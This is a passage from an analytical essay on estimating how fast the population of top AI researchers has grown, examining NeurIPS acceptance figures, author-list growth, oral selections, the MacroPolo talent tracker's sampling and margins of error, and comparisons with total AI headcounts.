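| 2016 | 2,425 | 568 | 23.4% | 45 | 1.9 | |
| 2017 | 3,240 | 691 | 21.3% | 41 | 1.3 | |
| 2018 | 4,856 | 1,009 | 20.8% | 30 | 0.6 | |
| 2019 | 6,743 | 1,427 | 21.2% | 36 | 0.5 | about 5,500 slots |
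| 2020 | 9,467 | 1,899 | 20.1% | 106 | 1.1 | |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 25.6% | 55 | 0.6 | |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 2,671 | 25.7% | 190 | 1.8 | about 12,400 slots |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 3,218 | 26.1% | 67 | 0.5 | over 13,000 people |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 4,035 | 25.7% | 61 | 0.4 | |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% | 77 | 0.4 | about 34,900 slots |

The sources disagree slightly. MacroPolo lists 6,614 submissions and 1,428 acceptances for 2019. For 2022 it gives both 2,671 and 2,761 acceptances, but only the first fits its acceptance rate of 25.7%. Paper Copilot's row for 2025 is more misleading. It lists a "total" of 5,526 papers and an acceptance rate of 95%, but that total includes only papers public on OpenReview, and most rejected papers are not public there.

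NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page lists 24 September as the decision date. The October newsletter has numbers for tutorials and the journal track but not for the main track.

Submissions grew by 21.4% a year from 2019 to 2025. The acceptance rate rose from 21.2% to 24.5%, which added another 2.5% a year and brought the growth in accepted papers to 24%. Most of the change in the rate came in 2021, when it rose from 20% to almost 26%, so NeurIPS accepted 23% more papers than in 2020 despite receiving 4% fewer submissions. Someone counting accepted papers would mistake this for rapid growth in elite research. At the 2020 rate, NeurIPS would have accepted about 1,830 papers instead of 2,334.

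CVPR had a similar jump in 2026. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports 16,092 submissions, 24% more than in 2025, and 4,089 accepted papers. Since abinzzz counts 2,871 CVPR papers for 2025, acceptances rose by 42%. The acceptance rate rose from about 22% to 25%. A programme co-chair correctly describes the rate as "consistently in the low-to-mid 20% range", but the rise within that range meant that accepted papers grew much faster than submissions.

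### More names on each paper

MacroPolo's sample of 175 papers for 2019 averages 3.9 authors per paper, and its sample of 186 papers for 2022 averages 4.7. A later sample of papers from 2025 averages about 6.6. I multiplied each average by that year's number of accepted papers to estimate the author slots in the table. The estimated number of slots grew more than sixfold in six years.

| Component of growth, 2019–2025 | Growth a year |
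|---|---|
| Submissions | 21.4% |
| Acceptance rate | 2.5% |
| Authors per paper | 9.4% |
| Author slots (all three multiplied together) | 36.0% |

The number of authors per paper grew three times as fast as its average rate since 1987, which is about 3% a year. This increase accounts for nearly 30% of the growth in slots, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the three components add up to the total.

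Whether this part of the growth is real depends on what the extra authors did. Suppose six people in a laboratory write two papers with three names on each. If they start putting all six names on both papers, the number of slots doubles while the people, the papers and the work stay the same. If the laboratory instead hires six engineers and lists them as authors, effort has doubled. But if the engineers already worked there and used to be thanked in the acknowledgements, listing them as authors doubles the number of unique authors without any increase in effort, and the author lists look the same as if they had just been hired.

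The averages are also uncertain. If the number of authors per paper has a standard deviation of about 2.5, a sample of 175 papers gives an average accurate to within about 0.4. The 2025 average matters most, since it produces the fastest growth. Paper Copilot provides a rough check. The eight largest countries in its data have 26,167 author entries across 5,526 papers, which is 4.7 authors per paper if each entry is one slot, before adding the rest of the world. If the 2025 average were 6.0 instead of 6.6, slots would have grown by 34% a year, so a moderate error in the sample would not change the conclusion.

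### People with many papers

The number of people is smaller than the number of slots because some people have several papers. If NeurIPS papers in 2023 had about 5.3 authors on average, a third of the way from the 2022 average of 4.7 to the 2025 average of 6.6, the year's 3,218 papers had about 17,000 slots. Azad and Banu count just over 13,000 unique authors, so the average author filled about 1.3 slots. (They do not say whether their count includes the special tracks. If it does, the true average for the main track is higher.)

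At the same ratio, NeurIPS had about 4,200 unique authors in 2019 and 27,000 in 2025, which is growth of 36% a year, the same as for slots. But the ratio has probably risen. If it rose from 1.2 slots per person in 2019 to 1.4 in 2025, unique authors grew by about 33% a year. Neither rate is reliable without matching the names for both years, because the two differ only in what they assume about the ratio.

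Conference attendance would be a poor substitute for counting authors, because many authors don't attend and many people who do attend have no paper. NeurIPS's official fact sheet gives 13,000 attendees in 2019 and about 26,400 registrants in 2025, growth of only 12.5% a year.

Azad and Banu call an author prolific if they have at least five papers at one conference in one year. They admit the threshold is arbitrary, but five papers amount to about 50 pages of research, not counting appendices. The number of prolific authors has risen at most of the 11 conferences. NeurIPS had more than 250 in 2023, about 2% of its authors. Those 250 people filled at least 1,250 author slots, which accounts for about a quarter of the gap between 17,000 slots and 13,000 people. The rest of the gap comes from the much larger group with two to four papers.

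Some people have had more than 20 papers at a single CVPR, and in 2023 one person had over 80 across the 11 conferences. At CVPR that year, 1% of authors were on more than half of the papers, while at IJCAI, which caps submissions, prolific authors were on less than 3%.

The CVPR figure is easy to misread because it counts a paper in full if any of its authors is prolific. If one in six authors on each of those papers was prolific, the prolific group's fractional share would be only about 8% of the conference. Azad and Banu doubt that anyone can contribute substantially to 25 papers at one conference. They cite the Association for Computing Machinery's rule that every author must make a significant intellectual contribution.

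An elite count can include a prolific author once or once per paper. Counting each person once misses any real difference in contribution between someone with 25 papers and someone with one. Counting every author slot makes the first person equal to 25 researchers, which is hard to believe when most of the papers probably come from students and collaborators. For a growth rate, counting people is safer because one person can supply only one researcher-year per year.

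### Why orals are a poor measure of growth

MacroPolo uses the 955 people who wrote the 190 oral papers in 2022 as a proxy for the "most elite" AI researchers, approximately the top 2%. They are a reasonable sample of that year's leading researchers, but the number of orals is weak evidence of how many such researchers there are.

The number of orals rose from 36 in 2019 to 190 in 2022, or 74% a year, then fell to 77 in 2025, or 26% a year. Multiplying the 2019 and 2025 counts by the average number of authors per paper in each year's sample gives about 140 and 510 oral authors. The number of oral authors is a poor measure of elite talent, because it grew nearly sevenfold from 2019 to 2022 and then fell by almost half from 2022 to 2025 while submissions doubled.

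The start year matters as much. Measured to 2025, orals grew by 18% a year from 2015 and by 6% a year from 2016, but shrank by 6% a year from 2020. Starting in 2013 gives growth of 12% a year, which happens to be almost exactly the growth rate of the square root of submissions. A reader who saw only that result could mistake it for confirmation of Price's law.

The organisers decide how many talks to schedule. Three days with two sessions a day, four parallel rooms and three talks per session allow 72 orals. Adding one talk to each session makes 96, a third more, even if the papers are the same. The years with the most orals also had unusual formats. The conference was fully virtual in 2020, with 106 orals, and hybrid in 2022, with 190. Paper Copilot doesn't separate posters, spotlights and orals for 2022, so the 190 may include papers that the organisers would have called spotlights in another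 year.

The number of invited speakers also depends on programme design. NeurIPS had six in 2025 and lists 13 for 2026, when it meets at three sites, with six speakers in Sydney, four in Paris and three in Atlanta. The number of people worth inviting cannot have doubled in a year, so the increase must reflect the change in format.

Sources differ on the number of NeurIPS orals in 2025. Both root and Paper Copilot list 77 for the main track, while the NeurIPS fact sheet lists 87 under a heading that covers three tracks. Starting from 36 main-track orals in 2019, growth is 14% a year with the first figure and 16% with the second.

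### Main track or orals

The main track is better than orals for measuring growth over time, because its acceptance rate has stayed between 20% and 26% since 2014, while the share of orals has varied fivefold. But because that rate is so steady, the main track admits more people whenever submissions grow, even if no more researchers could meet the old standard.

Suppose a conference that accepts 5,000 of 20,000 submissions receives another 4,000 weak ones. If it keeps its standard constant, it still accepts 5,000, its acceptance rate falls from 25% to 21%, and the elite count doesn't grow. If it keeps its rate at 25%, it accepts 6,000, and the elite count grows by 20%, even though the extra 1,000 are mainly papers it would have rejected before.

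Software that writes papers could cause such an influx. NeurIPS checked the 969 submissions to its 2026 position-paper track with Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text. In 273 of them (28%), Pangram found text it classified as AI-generated in every passage it examined. Software may not have written those papers from beginning to end, and position papers may contain more AI-generated text than main-track papers do. Among papers that ICLR accepted for 2026, the figure was 1%, so reviewers may be rejecting many such papers. If so, submissions could become a worse guide to the size of the field than accepted papers.

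Physical space may also have affected the number of main-track papers. In the forum post, root collects reports of papers rejected in 2025 despite scores such as 5, 5, 5 and 4 out of 6, and blames a lack of room at the venue. The evidence is anecdotal, and the NeurIPS programme chairs, who saw all the decisions, say that the number of accepted papers was well below the venue's capacity. If root were right, the number of main-track papers would depend partly on the size of the building, much as the number of orals depends on the timetable.

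Orals can still show whether the top tier has a different makeup from the rest. According to 鉅亨網, American institutions had about 32% of all ICLR papers in 2026 but about 40% of the orals, while mainland Chinese institutions had about 44% of the papers and 30% of the orals. These shares do not depend on how many talks the organisers schedule, unless there are so few that the shares are mostly due to chance.

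### Repairs and what they cost

One fix is to ignore the labels and select a fixed share of submissions by review score, such as the top 2%. Organisers then cannot influence how many papers are selected. The method also uses information that the labels leave out, since the tiers' scores overlap. In 2025, according to Paper Copilot, orals averaged 4.83 and posters 4.25, but the lowest-scoring oral got 4.00 and the highest-scoring poster got 5.30.

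The first drawback is that only 251 of the roughly 16,000 papers NeurIPS did not accept in 2025 have public scores, so any rejected paper with high scores is likely to be missing from the top 2%. This fix works better for ICLR, which also publishes reviews of rejected papers.

Ties also make it difficult to select the top papers by score. The top 2% of submissions in 2025 is 432 papers. If each paper had four reviewers, average scores would be multiples of 0.25. If accepted papers' scores were also normally distributed, with Paper Copilot's mean of 4.31 and standard deviation of 0.35, about 280 papers would score 5 or more and about 690 would score exactly 4.75. Whoever is counting would need another rule to choose about 150 of those 690.

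Even with complete scores and no ties, this list would cover a fixed share of submissions, so it would have grown by 21% a year from 2019 to 2025, just as submissions did. It is useful only for studying who is at the top.

A fixed score, such as an average of 5, could show whether the number of very good papers has grown faster or slower than the conference if the scoring scale stayed the same. But NeurIPS moved to a shorter scale, so posters averaged 5.81 in 2024 and 4.25 in 2025. Converting between the two scales would require reviewers to score the same papers on both. Reviewers may also have become more generous. NeurIPS reports that some reviewers in 2025 raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private.

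Combining orals with spotlights is easier. Together they made up between 2.5% and 4.1% of submissions in every year from 2019 to 2025 for which Paper Copilot has both figures, a much narrower range than for orals alone. Their number rose from 200 in 2019 to about 765 in 2025, or 25% a year. But the number nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025 while submissions rose by 38%, so organisers evidently change the size of this tier too. Combining the two also fails for 2016, when NeurIPS had no spotlights in Paper Copilot's data, and for 2022.

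None of these repairs deals with growing author lists, but counting only the first and last author of each paper would. This still includes most students who lead a project and most of their supervisors. Each paper then has at most two author slots, so the number of slots grows at about the same rate as the number of papers. However, the rule leaves out everyone in the middle, including engineers whose work made a large experiment possible, and it makes no sense for alphabetical lists.

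Another option is to require main-track papers in at least two of the past three years. This excludes people who appear once as a minor co-author and reduces the effect of a lucky acceptance, but it also excludes every first-time author, however good, until the next year at the earliest. If growth is steady, this delay lowers the count but not its growth rate. If growth accelerates, the count reflects this late, and a forecaster using the latest few years would underestimate g_act.

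## The MacroPolo tracker and the studies that continue it

A conference's author list gives each person's name and usually their employer, but not where they studied or worked before. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's now-closed think tank in Chicago, looked up this information one person at a time for a sample of NeurIPS authors.

### How the tracker works

Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee built the first edition from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, according to the Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (2020). MacroPolo followed the same steps for the second edition, which covers NeurIPS 2022.

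1. Draw accepted papers at random: 175 for 2019 and 186 for 2022.
2. List everyone who wrote them, which gives 675 authors for 2019 and 867 for 2022.
3. Look up each author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources, and record their universities, their employer and whether they are still a student.
4. Use the country of the first degree as the author's country of origin. If an author has several employers, use the one that matches the email address on the paper.
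5. Record both the country where the author works and the country where the employer has its headquarters. Someone at Tencent's American office works in the United States for a Chinese institution.

For its "most elite" group, the 955 oral authors of 2022, MacroPolo looked up everyone instead of drawing a sample.

MacroPolo's earlier study of NeurIPS 2018, *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), used a less laborious method. Of 3,824 authors, 1,087 had Chinese surnames, and MacroPolo looked up 69 of those. From them it estimated that 955 authors, or 25%, were Chinese-born (the match with the 955 oral authors of 2022 is a coincidence). The stated margin of 7.8% applies to the 1,087, so it is about 85 people, or 2 percentage points of the whole conference. The later samples of 675 and 867 could not give so small a margin, because the surname filter had already excluded most authors who weren't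 Chinese-born. However, the method works for only one country and misses anyone from China without a Chinese surname.

The 3,824 "authors" are probably author slots. NeurIPS accepted 1,009 papers in 2018, so 3,824 works out to 3.8 names per paper, almost the same as the 3.9 slots per paper in the 2019 sample. If the 3,824 were distinct people, there would be more than 3.8 slots per paper, because some people wrote more than one paper.

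The only MacroPolo study that comes close to giving a growth rate is *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, which estimates that NeurIPS had about 100 authors with a first degree from China in 2009 and nearly 1,000 a decade later. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* attributes the analysis to Joy Dantong Ma, MacroPolo's associate director. Those estimates imply growth of about 26% a year if the decade is ten years, or 29% if it is the nine years between the 2009 and 2018 conferences. But the number of papers NeurIPS accepted grew by 23% a year from 2013 to 2018, so a group with a constant share of the conference would have grown almost as fast.

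### What the studies found

The best-known result is from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which found that the share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* repeated the method on 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found 51%. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports the result as half of all presenting researchers, and adds that about 37% of top researchers are now based in China.

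Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that the share of authors working at American institutions fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From China (mainly by first degree) | 25% | 29% | 47% | 51% |
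| Working at American institutions | | 59% | 42% | |
| Working at Chinese institutions, or in China for 2025 | | 11% | 28% | about 37% |
| Authors from China who work there or for Chinese institutions, as a share of all authors from China | 33% | 34% or 37% | | nearly 70% |

The last row has two values for 2019 because there are two ways of recording a workplace. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) finds that 34% of China-educated authors lived in China, while Sheehan and Zhuang find that 37% worked for Chinese institutions. City AM says the 2025 figure is more than double the 2019 share, which is about right if the 2019 share is 34% but wrong if it is 37%.

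MacroPolo's editions also give slightly different figures for 2019. In 2020 it reported that 53% of the 2019 authors worked outside the country of their first degree. The second edition gives 42% for 2022 and describes this as a fall of 13 percentage points, which implies 55% for 2019.

All these percentages compare different people at different dates, so they can't show whether anyone moved. A fall in the American share could mean that researchers left the United States or that new authors appeared elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, addressed this by going back to the 2019 sample. Exactly 100 of its 675 authors had studied in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were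 professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs.

Losing 13 people in six years works out to about 2.3% a year. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from 79% to 92%, and even 79% would rule out a mass return by this group. New arrivals may still have declined, and Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that more young Chinese researchers now stay at home from the start. Departures seem to explain little of the fall in the American share, which would mean that most of it came from new authors.

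In the follow-up, all 100 people still had a research job or a place at some institution six years later, whether or not they had a paper at NeurIPS in 2025. As a measure of effort, a count of one year's authors therefore misses people who contribute researcher-years but do not publish there that year.

### Where the 7-point margin comes from

MacroPolo gives its 2022 estimates a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. It does not show the calculation, but the usual formula gives the same figure if the sample size is the number of papers rather than authors.

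1. For a share near 50%, where sampling error is largest, the margin from n independent draws is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or 0.98/√n.
2. With 186 papers, this is 0.98/√186, or 7.2 points.
3. The sample covers 7% of the 2,671 accepted papers, which reduces the error a little. Multiplying by √((2,671 − 186)/(2,671 − 1)), or 0.965, gives 6.9 points.

The same calculation for 2019 also gives 6.9 points. Treating the 867 authors in 2022 as independent draws would give 3.2.

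The formula also explains the sample sizes. For a 7-point margin of error, it requires 173 papers for 2019 and 183 for 2022, close to the 175 and 186 that MacroPolo drew. It never requires more than 196 papers for that margin, however many papers NeurIPS accepts.

### Why co-authors are not independent

Co-authors often work in the same laboratory, and laboratories often recruit through their professors' contacts. If one author of a paper studied in China, the others are more likely than average to have studied there too. A second author from the same paper therefore adds less information than an author from a different paper.

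Statisticians measure this likeness with an intraclass correlation. It is 0 if co-authors are no more alike than authors picked at random, and 1 if everyone on a paper has the same origin. If every paper has m authors and the correlation is ρ, a sample of n authors has an effective size of n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Papers with long author lists make the problem worse, because one laboratory then supplies a large block of the sample. A standard correction replaces m, the mean number of authors per paper, with m + s²/m, where s is the standard deviation. In the 2022 sample, m is 4.7. If s is about 2.5, the corrected value is about 6.0.

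| Correlation between co-authors | Effective number of authors, 2022 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 867 | 3.2 points |
| 0.25 | 385 | 4.8 points |
| 0.5 | 248 | 6.0 points |
| 0.75 | 183 | 7.0 points |
| 1 | 145 | 7.9 points |

MacroPolo's 7-point margin is therefore cautious unless the correlation between co-authors is above about 0.75. That seems unlikely for a conference where international teams are common, though anyone with the raw data could check it in a few minutes.

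Margins of error are much wider for smaller groups. In the 2018 study, MacroPolo reported that 78% of Chinese-born researchers with American graduate degrees had stayed in the United States. That figure is based on 11 of 14 people, and MacroPolo gives it a margin of error of 22 points.

### Whether the 18-point rise survives

The 2019 and 2022 samples are separate, so their margins of error combine as √(6.9² + 6.9²), or 9.8 points. The rise from 29% to 47% is 18 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 28. Even if all co-authors had the same origin, the combined margin would be about 11 points, so sampling error can't account for the rise.

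The increase in China's share from 47% in 2022 to 51% in 2025 could easily be chance. A sample of 600 papers has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the combined margin for the change between the two years is 8 points, so the share may not have risen at all.

Concluding that the rise has stalled would be just as premature. A steady climb from 29% in 2019 to 51% in 2025 would have passed through 40% in 2022. MacroPolo's estimate for that year is 7 points higher, at the edge of its margin of error. Fast growth followed by a plateau fits the three samples best, but steady growth also fits if the 2022 sample was high by chance.

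Missing information could add errors that margins of error don't cover. MacroPolo's shares imply that about 108 of the 675 authors in 2019 had studied in China and worked at American institutions, but Sheehan and Zhuang count 100. One possible explanation is that MacroPolo calculated its shares only from people whose degrees it could find, who would be about 93% of the sample. If the other 7% had all studied in China, the 2019 share who studied there would be 34% instead of 29%, and if none of them had, it would be 27%. The 2018 study did leave out some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because it could not find their first degrees. Rounding or a difference in classification could also explain part of the gap between 108 and 100.

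This would cast doubt on the 18-point rise only if most of the missing authors in the 2019 sample had studied in China and most of those in the 2022 sample had studied elsewhere, which would be an odd pattern.

The tracker's percentages are shares of author slots, although MacroPolo presents them as shares of researchers. Because MacroPolo samples papers, people with more accepted papers are more likely to be included. In 2022, when the sample covered 7% of papers, a person with one paper had a 7% chance of selection and a person with ten had about a 52% chance.

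The difference matters if one group publishes more per person. Suppose authors from China filled 1.5 slots each in 2022 and everyone else filled 1.2. China's 47% of slots would then represent only 41% or 42% of people. MacroPolo could have corrected for this by weighting each sampled author by one divided by their number of papers at that conference, but it does not mention doing so in its methodology.

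### "Top 20%" is an acceptance rate

MacroPolo describes NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. It bases this figure on the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019 by its count, and it kept the label for 2022, when the rate was 25.7%. But the acceptance rate is the share of papers accepted, which can be quite different from the share of people who get a paper accepted.

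The 2019 figures allow an estimate of the share of researchers submitting papers who had at least one accepted. *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post, quotes the first tracker's count of 15,920 researchers who submitted papers that year. The accepted papers had about 5,500 author slots. If nobody had more than one accepted paper, 35% of those who submitted were successful. If successful authors averaged 1.2 to 1.3 slots each, there were 4,200 to 4,600 of them, or 26% to 29% of those who submitted.

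The share of people with an accepted paper is higher than the share of papers accepted because many people submit more than one. If submissions averaged about 3.9 authors, as accepted papers did, the 15,920 people were listed as authors nearly 26,000 times, or an average of 1.6 times each. If each paper has a 21.6% chance of acceptance and decisions are independent, someone with two submissions has a 39% chance of getting at least one accepted.

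More submissions per person can inflate the measured growth in top researchers. If everyone at a conference went from one submission to two and the acceptance rate stayed at 21.6%, the number of people with an accepted paper could rise by 78% with no new researchers in the field. The group would still be labeled "top 20%" because that label is based on the acceptance rate.

The label also leaves out AI researchers who did not submit to NeurIPS, such as those who work on robotics or publish in journals instead. They are in neither the top 20% nor the bottom 80%, so NeurIPS authors are a smaller share of the field than any of these percentages. How much smaller depends on who counts as an AI researcher.

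### "Top 2%" has meant several things

MacroPolo changed its label for oral authors between studies, and the share of submissions accepted as orals changed more. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2018 Venue Overview* gives the submission and oral counts for 2018.

| Conference | MacroPolo's label for oral authors | Orals | Orals as a share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | top 1% | 30 | 0.6% |
| 2019 | most elite | 36 | 0.5% |
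| 2022 | most elite, top 2% | 190 | 1.8% |

The "most elite" group for 2022 is therefore more than three times as inclusive as the one for 2019, so the two groups' national makeup could differ even if nothing about the researchers had changed.

In the 2018 study, 10 of the 113 oral authors were Chinese-born, or 9%, against 25% of all authors. If China's share rises by the same amount each time the selected group doubles in size, widening the orals from 0.6% to 1.8% of submissions would by itself raise China's share from 9% to about 14%. About five points of any rise in China's share of oral authors after 2019 may therefore reflect the wider selection rather than better research.

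MacroPolo says its 2022 oral figures have no margin of error because it looked up every author. That is true for counting who gave talks in 2022, but if the talks are meant to represent a larger group of excellent researchers, the programme committee's choice of papers acts as a noisy sample. MacroPolo cites an analysis by Jeffrey Ding that found 14% of oral authors at the 2017 conference were of Chinese origin. The drop to 9% in 2018 is far more likely to reflect which few papers the committee picked than a real decline in one year. For 10 people out of 113, chance gives a range of roughly 5% to 16%, and allowing for co-authors who share an origin would widen it.

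### A "version 3.0" to avoid

MacroPolo said in its closing notice that its website was an archive and would carry no new work. Yet the address that carried this notice now hosts a site called MacroPolo Archive, which offers a "Version 3.0" of the tracker. The site does not name its operator, and nothing on it establishes a connection with the Paulson Institute or the people who built the original tracker.

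The site's figures should not be used in any count. Its tracker page, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, puts the share of authors educated in China at 38%, while its home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, puts it at 47%. The tracker page also puts the share of China-educated researchers still working in China at 11%, down from 16% in 2019. MacroPolo's figure for 2019 was 34%, and The Economist's analysis found nearly 70% for 2025. In the original data, 11% was the share of all authors who worked at Chinese institutions in 2019, so someone may have applied an old number to the wrong group.

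The stated method is also inconsistent with the page's own figures. The page describes the 4,622 unique researchers as everyone who wrote an accepted paper at three conferences, but it lists 9,087 papers for those conferences. That would be about one author for every two papers.

Older reports that link to the archive are a particular problem because the methodology page there no longer gives sample sizes or margins of error. MacroPolo's original site still has both. Anyone citing the tracker can check that a page gives the sample sizes, which are 675 authors for 2019 and 867 for 2022.

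### Using a tracker to measure growth

Combining a tracker's shares with a conference's total shows which groups account for the conference's growth. The figures below are the estimated number of NeurIPS author slots multiplied by China's share.

| Author slots by first degree | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,600 | 5,800 | 17,800 | 49% |
| Everywhere else | 3,900 | 6,600 | 17,100 | 28% |
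| Total | 5,500 | 12,400 | 34,900 | 36% |

The estimate for China is rough. Moving the 2019 share up or down by 7 points puts China's growth rate anywhere from 44% to 57% a year. The gap between the two groups is still too wide for sampling error to explain.

Some of the growth in NeurIPS authors may come from researchers in China who already published elsewhere and began submitting to NeurIPS as it became more important to their careers. They would add to the conference's author count without adding to the world's research effort. If they accounted for all growth above 28% a year, the growth rate relevant to a forecast would be 28%, not 36%. Their share of the growth can't be determined from the tracker, because MacroPolo recorded where authors studied and worked but not when they began doing AI research. Adding the year of each author's first AI paper would help separate new researchers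 from established ones who are new to NeurIPS.

Movement between countries matters much less for a forecast of AGI. MacroPolo calculated that if every researcher of Chinese origin had to leave the United States, America would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers and China's number would more than double. The world total would at first stay the same, although the move might well disrupt people's work.

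An analyst could also use a sample like MacroPolo's to estimate how many distinct authors a conference had, without matching names across the full author list. The analyst would look up how many accepted papers each sampled author had at that year's conference, divide one by that number, and average the results. Multiplying the average by the total number of author slots gives the estimate.

For example, suppose 70% of sampled authors had one paper, 20% had two and 10% had four. The average would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.825, and 12,400 slots would mean about 10,200 people. Even if co-authors always had the same number of papers as each other, a sample of 186 papers would give an estimate within about 5%. An error of that size at both the start and end of a six-year period would change the annual growth rate by only about one percentage point.

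Neither MacroPolo nor The Economist has published such an estimate. Their samples all come from NeurIPS and cover only 2019, 2022 and 2025. A forecaster who needs effort for each year from 2010 would have to draw new samples for most of the period, and the total would still cover only one conference.

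## Comparing elite counts with total headcount

The available data do not show whether the number of top AI researchers has grown faster or more slowly than the field as a whole. Depending on which elite series is compared with which total, the elite has grown at anywhere from zero to nearly three times the field's rate. Most of that spread comes from selection rules and the choice of total.

### What the totals count

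Headcounts for the same places can differ by a factor of ten. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, puts the number of active AI researchers in China at 30,000, based on Dimensions, a research database run by Ellis's employer, Digital Science. City AM reports that this is more than the United States, Britain and Europe have combined, so Digital Science's total for the three must be below 30,000.

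Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a later edition of the yearly survey that Davidson used, reports 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States. The figure comes from Zeki, a data company that looks for people who have produced papers, datasets or models. Zeki's "top" US group is more than seven times as large as Digital Science's total for the United States, Britain and Europe.

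Counts based on professional profiles are larger still. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, finds about 1.6 million AI professionals in 84 countries, excluding China for lack of data. Interface sorts them into three tiers. Tier 0 covers people in non-technical jobs in the AI industry and people in other fields who have shown an interest in AI. Tier 1 covers software and data professionals, and Tier 2 covers people who develop, apply or study deep learning. Only Tier 2 resembles a count of researchers, but it also includes engineers who apply existing methods.

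Germany shows how far the definitions diverge within one country. The last row comes from ICLR (2026), whose fact sheet lists participants by country.

| Who counts in Germany | Number |
|---|---|
| Everyone in Interface's three tiers | about 117,000 |
| Zeki's "top AI authors and inventors" | 48,520 |
| Interface's Tier 2 | over 17,000 |
| Participants at ICLR 2026 | 406 |

More than a decade ago, Sinick and his co-author found 260,000 AI authors in Microsoft's academic database, while the field's professional societies had between 1,000 and 7,000 members each. A person can get into an author database with one paper, written at any time and possibly as a minor co-author, whereas joining a society takes enough commitment to pay a yearly fee. Profile counts depend on how people describe their own jobs.

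An inflated headcount would do no harm in a forecast if it stayed in proportion to the true number, but misclassifying people can also distort growth. Interface assigned the tiers with a language model, which was right on 80 of 100 hand-classified profiles. Suppose 10% of a workforce truly belongs in Tier 2, and the model correctly places 80% of those people there but also places 8% of everyone else there. The measured Tier 2 share is then 15.2%, and nearly half the people counted don't belong in it. If the true Tier 2 doubles while the other tiers stay the same size, the measured number rises by only 53%.

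### How fast the totals have grown

The totals agree better on growth than on size, as long as they count papers or jobs:

- AI papers in Dimensions rose from just under 10,000 in 2000 to 60,000 in 2024, or about 8% a year.
- AI papers in OpenAlex, the open database that Stanford HAI uses, rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or 8.8% a year. Growth in the last year was 6.3%.
- The European Union's AI workforce doubled between 2016 and 2023, according to Interface, which is 10% a year.
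- The number of LinkedIn members in the United Arab Emirates who add AI skills to their profiles rose 80-fold between 2016 and 2025, or 63% a year.

The LinkedIn figure mostly measures how attractive the label has become, so its 80-fold rise in the Emirates is not good evidence that research effort there grew as much. Paper counts are a better measure, and earlier evidence suggests that the number of authors grows about as fast as the number of papers.

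Paper counts can also rise because researchers change their vocabulary. Stanford HAI identifies AI papers using software that matches titles and abstracts against 15,000 computer-science topics. It applies the latest version to every year, so the rule is constant. But if a researcher who used to write about "statistical prediction" now writes about "machine learning", the software may count only the new papers. Some of the growth in the count would then reflect work that was already going on.

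Conference attendance is a poor substitute for either an elite count or a total headcount. Stanford HAI counted 101,120 attendees at the leading AI conferences in 2025, 26% of them at NeurIPS, but this total counts people once for each conference they attended. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) republishes the series with a warning that online attendance makes it hard to compare years.

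Attendance also depends on where a conference is held. ICLR had 5,200 participants online in 2022, 3,758 in Rwanda in 2023, 11,137 in Singapore in 2025 and 9,954 in Brazil in 2026. Its attendance grew 38% a year from 2023 to 2026, but 18% a year from 2022 to 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, attendance fell by 11% while the number of accepted papers rose by 44%.

### The slope test

A counter can compare an elite series with a total in four steps.

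1. Take both for the same years and the same field, preferably from one source. Sinick and his co-author point out that when a source misjudges two numbers in a similar way, much of the error cancels in their ratio.
2. Take the logarithm of each number, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line.
3. Plot the log of the elite count against the log of the total and fit a line. If the slope is b, a 1% rise in the total goes with a rise of about b% in the elite. With only two dates, b is the elite's logarithmic growth divided by the total's.
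4. Compare b with the slope that the cut-off rule would produce by itself. This is 0 for a fixed number, 0.5 for a square root and 1 for a fixed share. For a fixed bar it depends on how citations or scores change, and it was 1.5 in the invented field used earlier to compare citation lists.

A slope below 1 means the elite grows more slowly than the total. Price's doubling times give a slope of 0.75 for higher-quality science against all of science, and 0.5 against lower-quality science.

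Elite counts and total counts should cover the same years, as AI patents illustrate. According to Stanford HAI, the United States had 12% of the AI patents granted in 2024 but received 52% of citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024. Some of this gap comes from the mismatched years rather than patent quality, because the United States had 43% of the grants in 2015, and those older patents have had longer to collect citations.

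A mistake about the field's boundary also changes the slope. If the elite and the field both grow 10% a year, the slope is 1. If changing vocabulary makes the field appear to grow 12%, the slope falls to 0.84, and an analyst could mistake this for a decline in average quality.

### Elite and total growth rates

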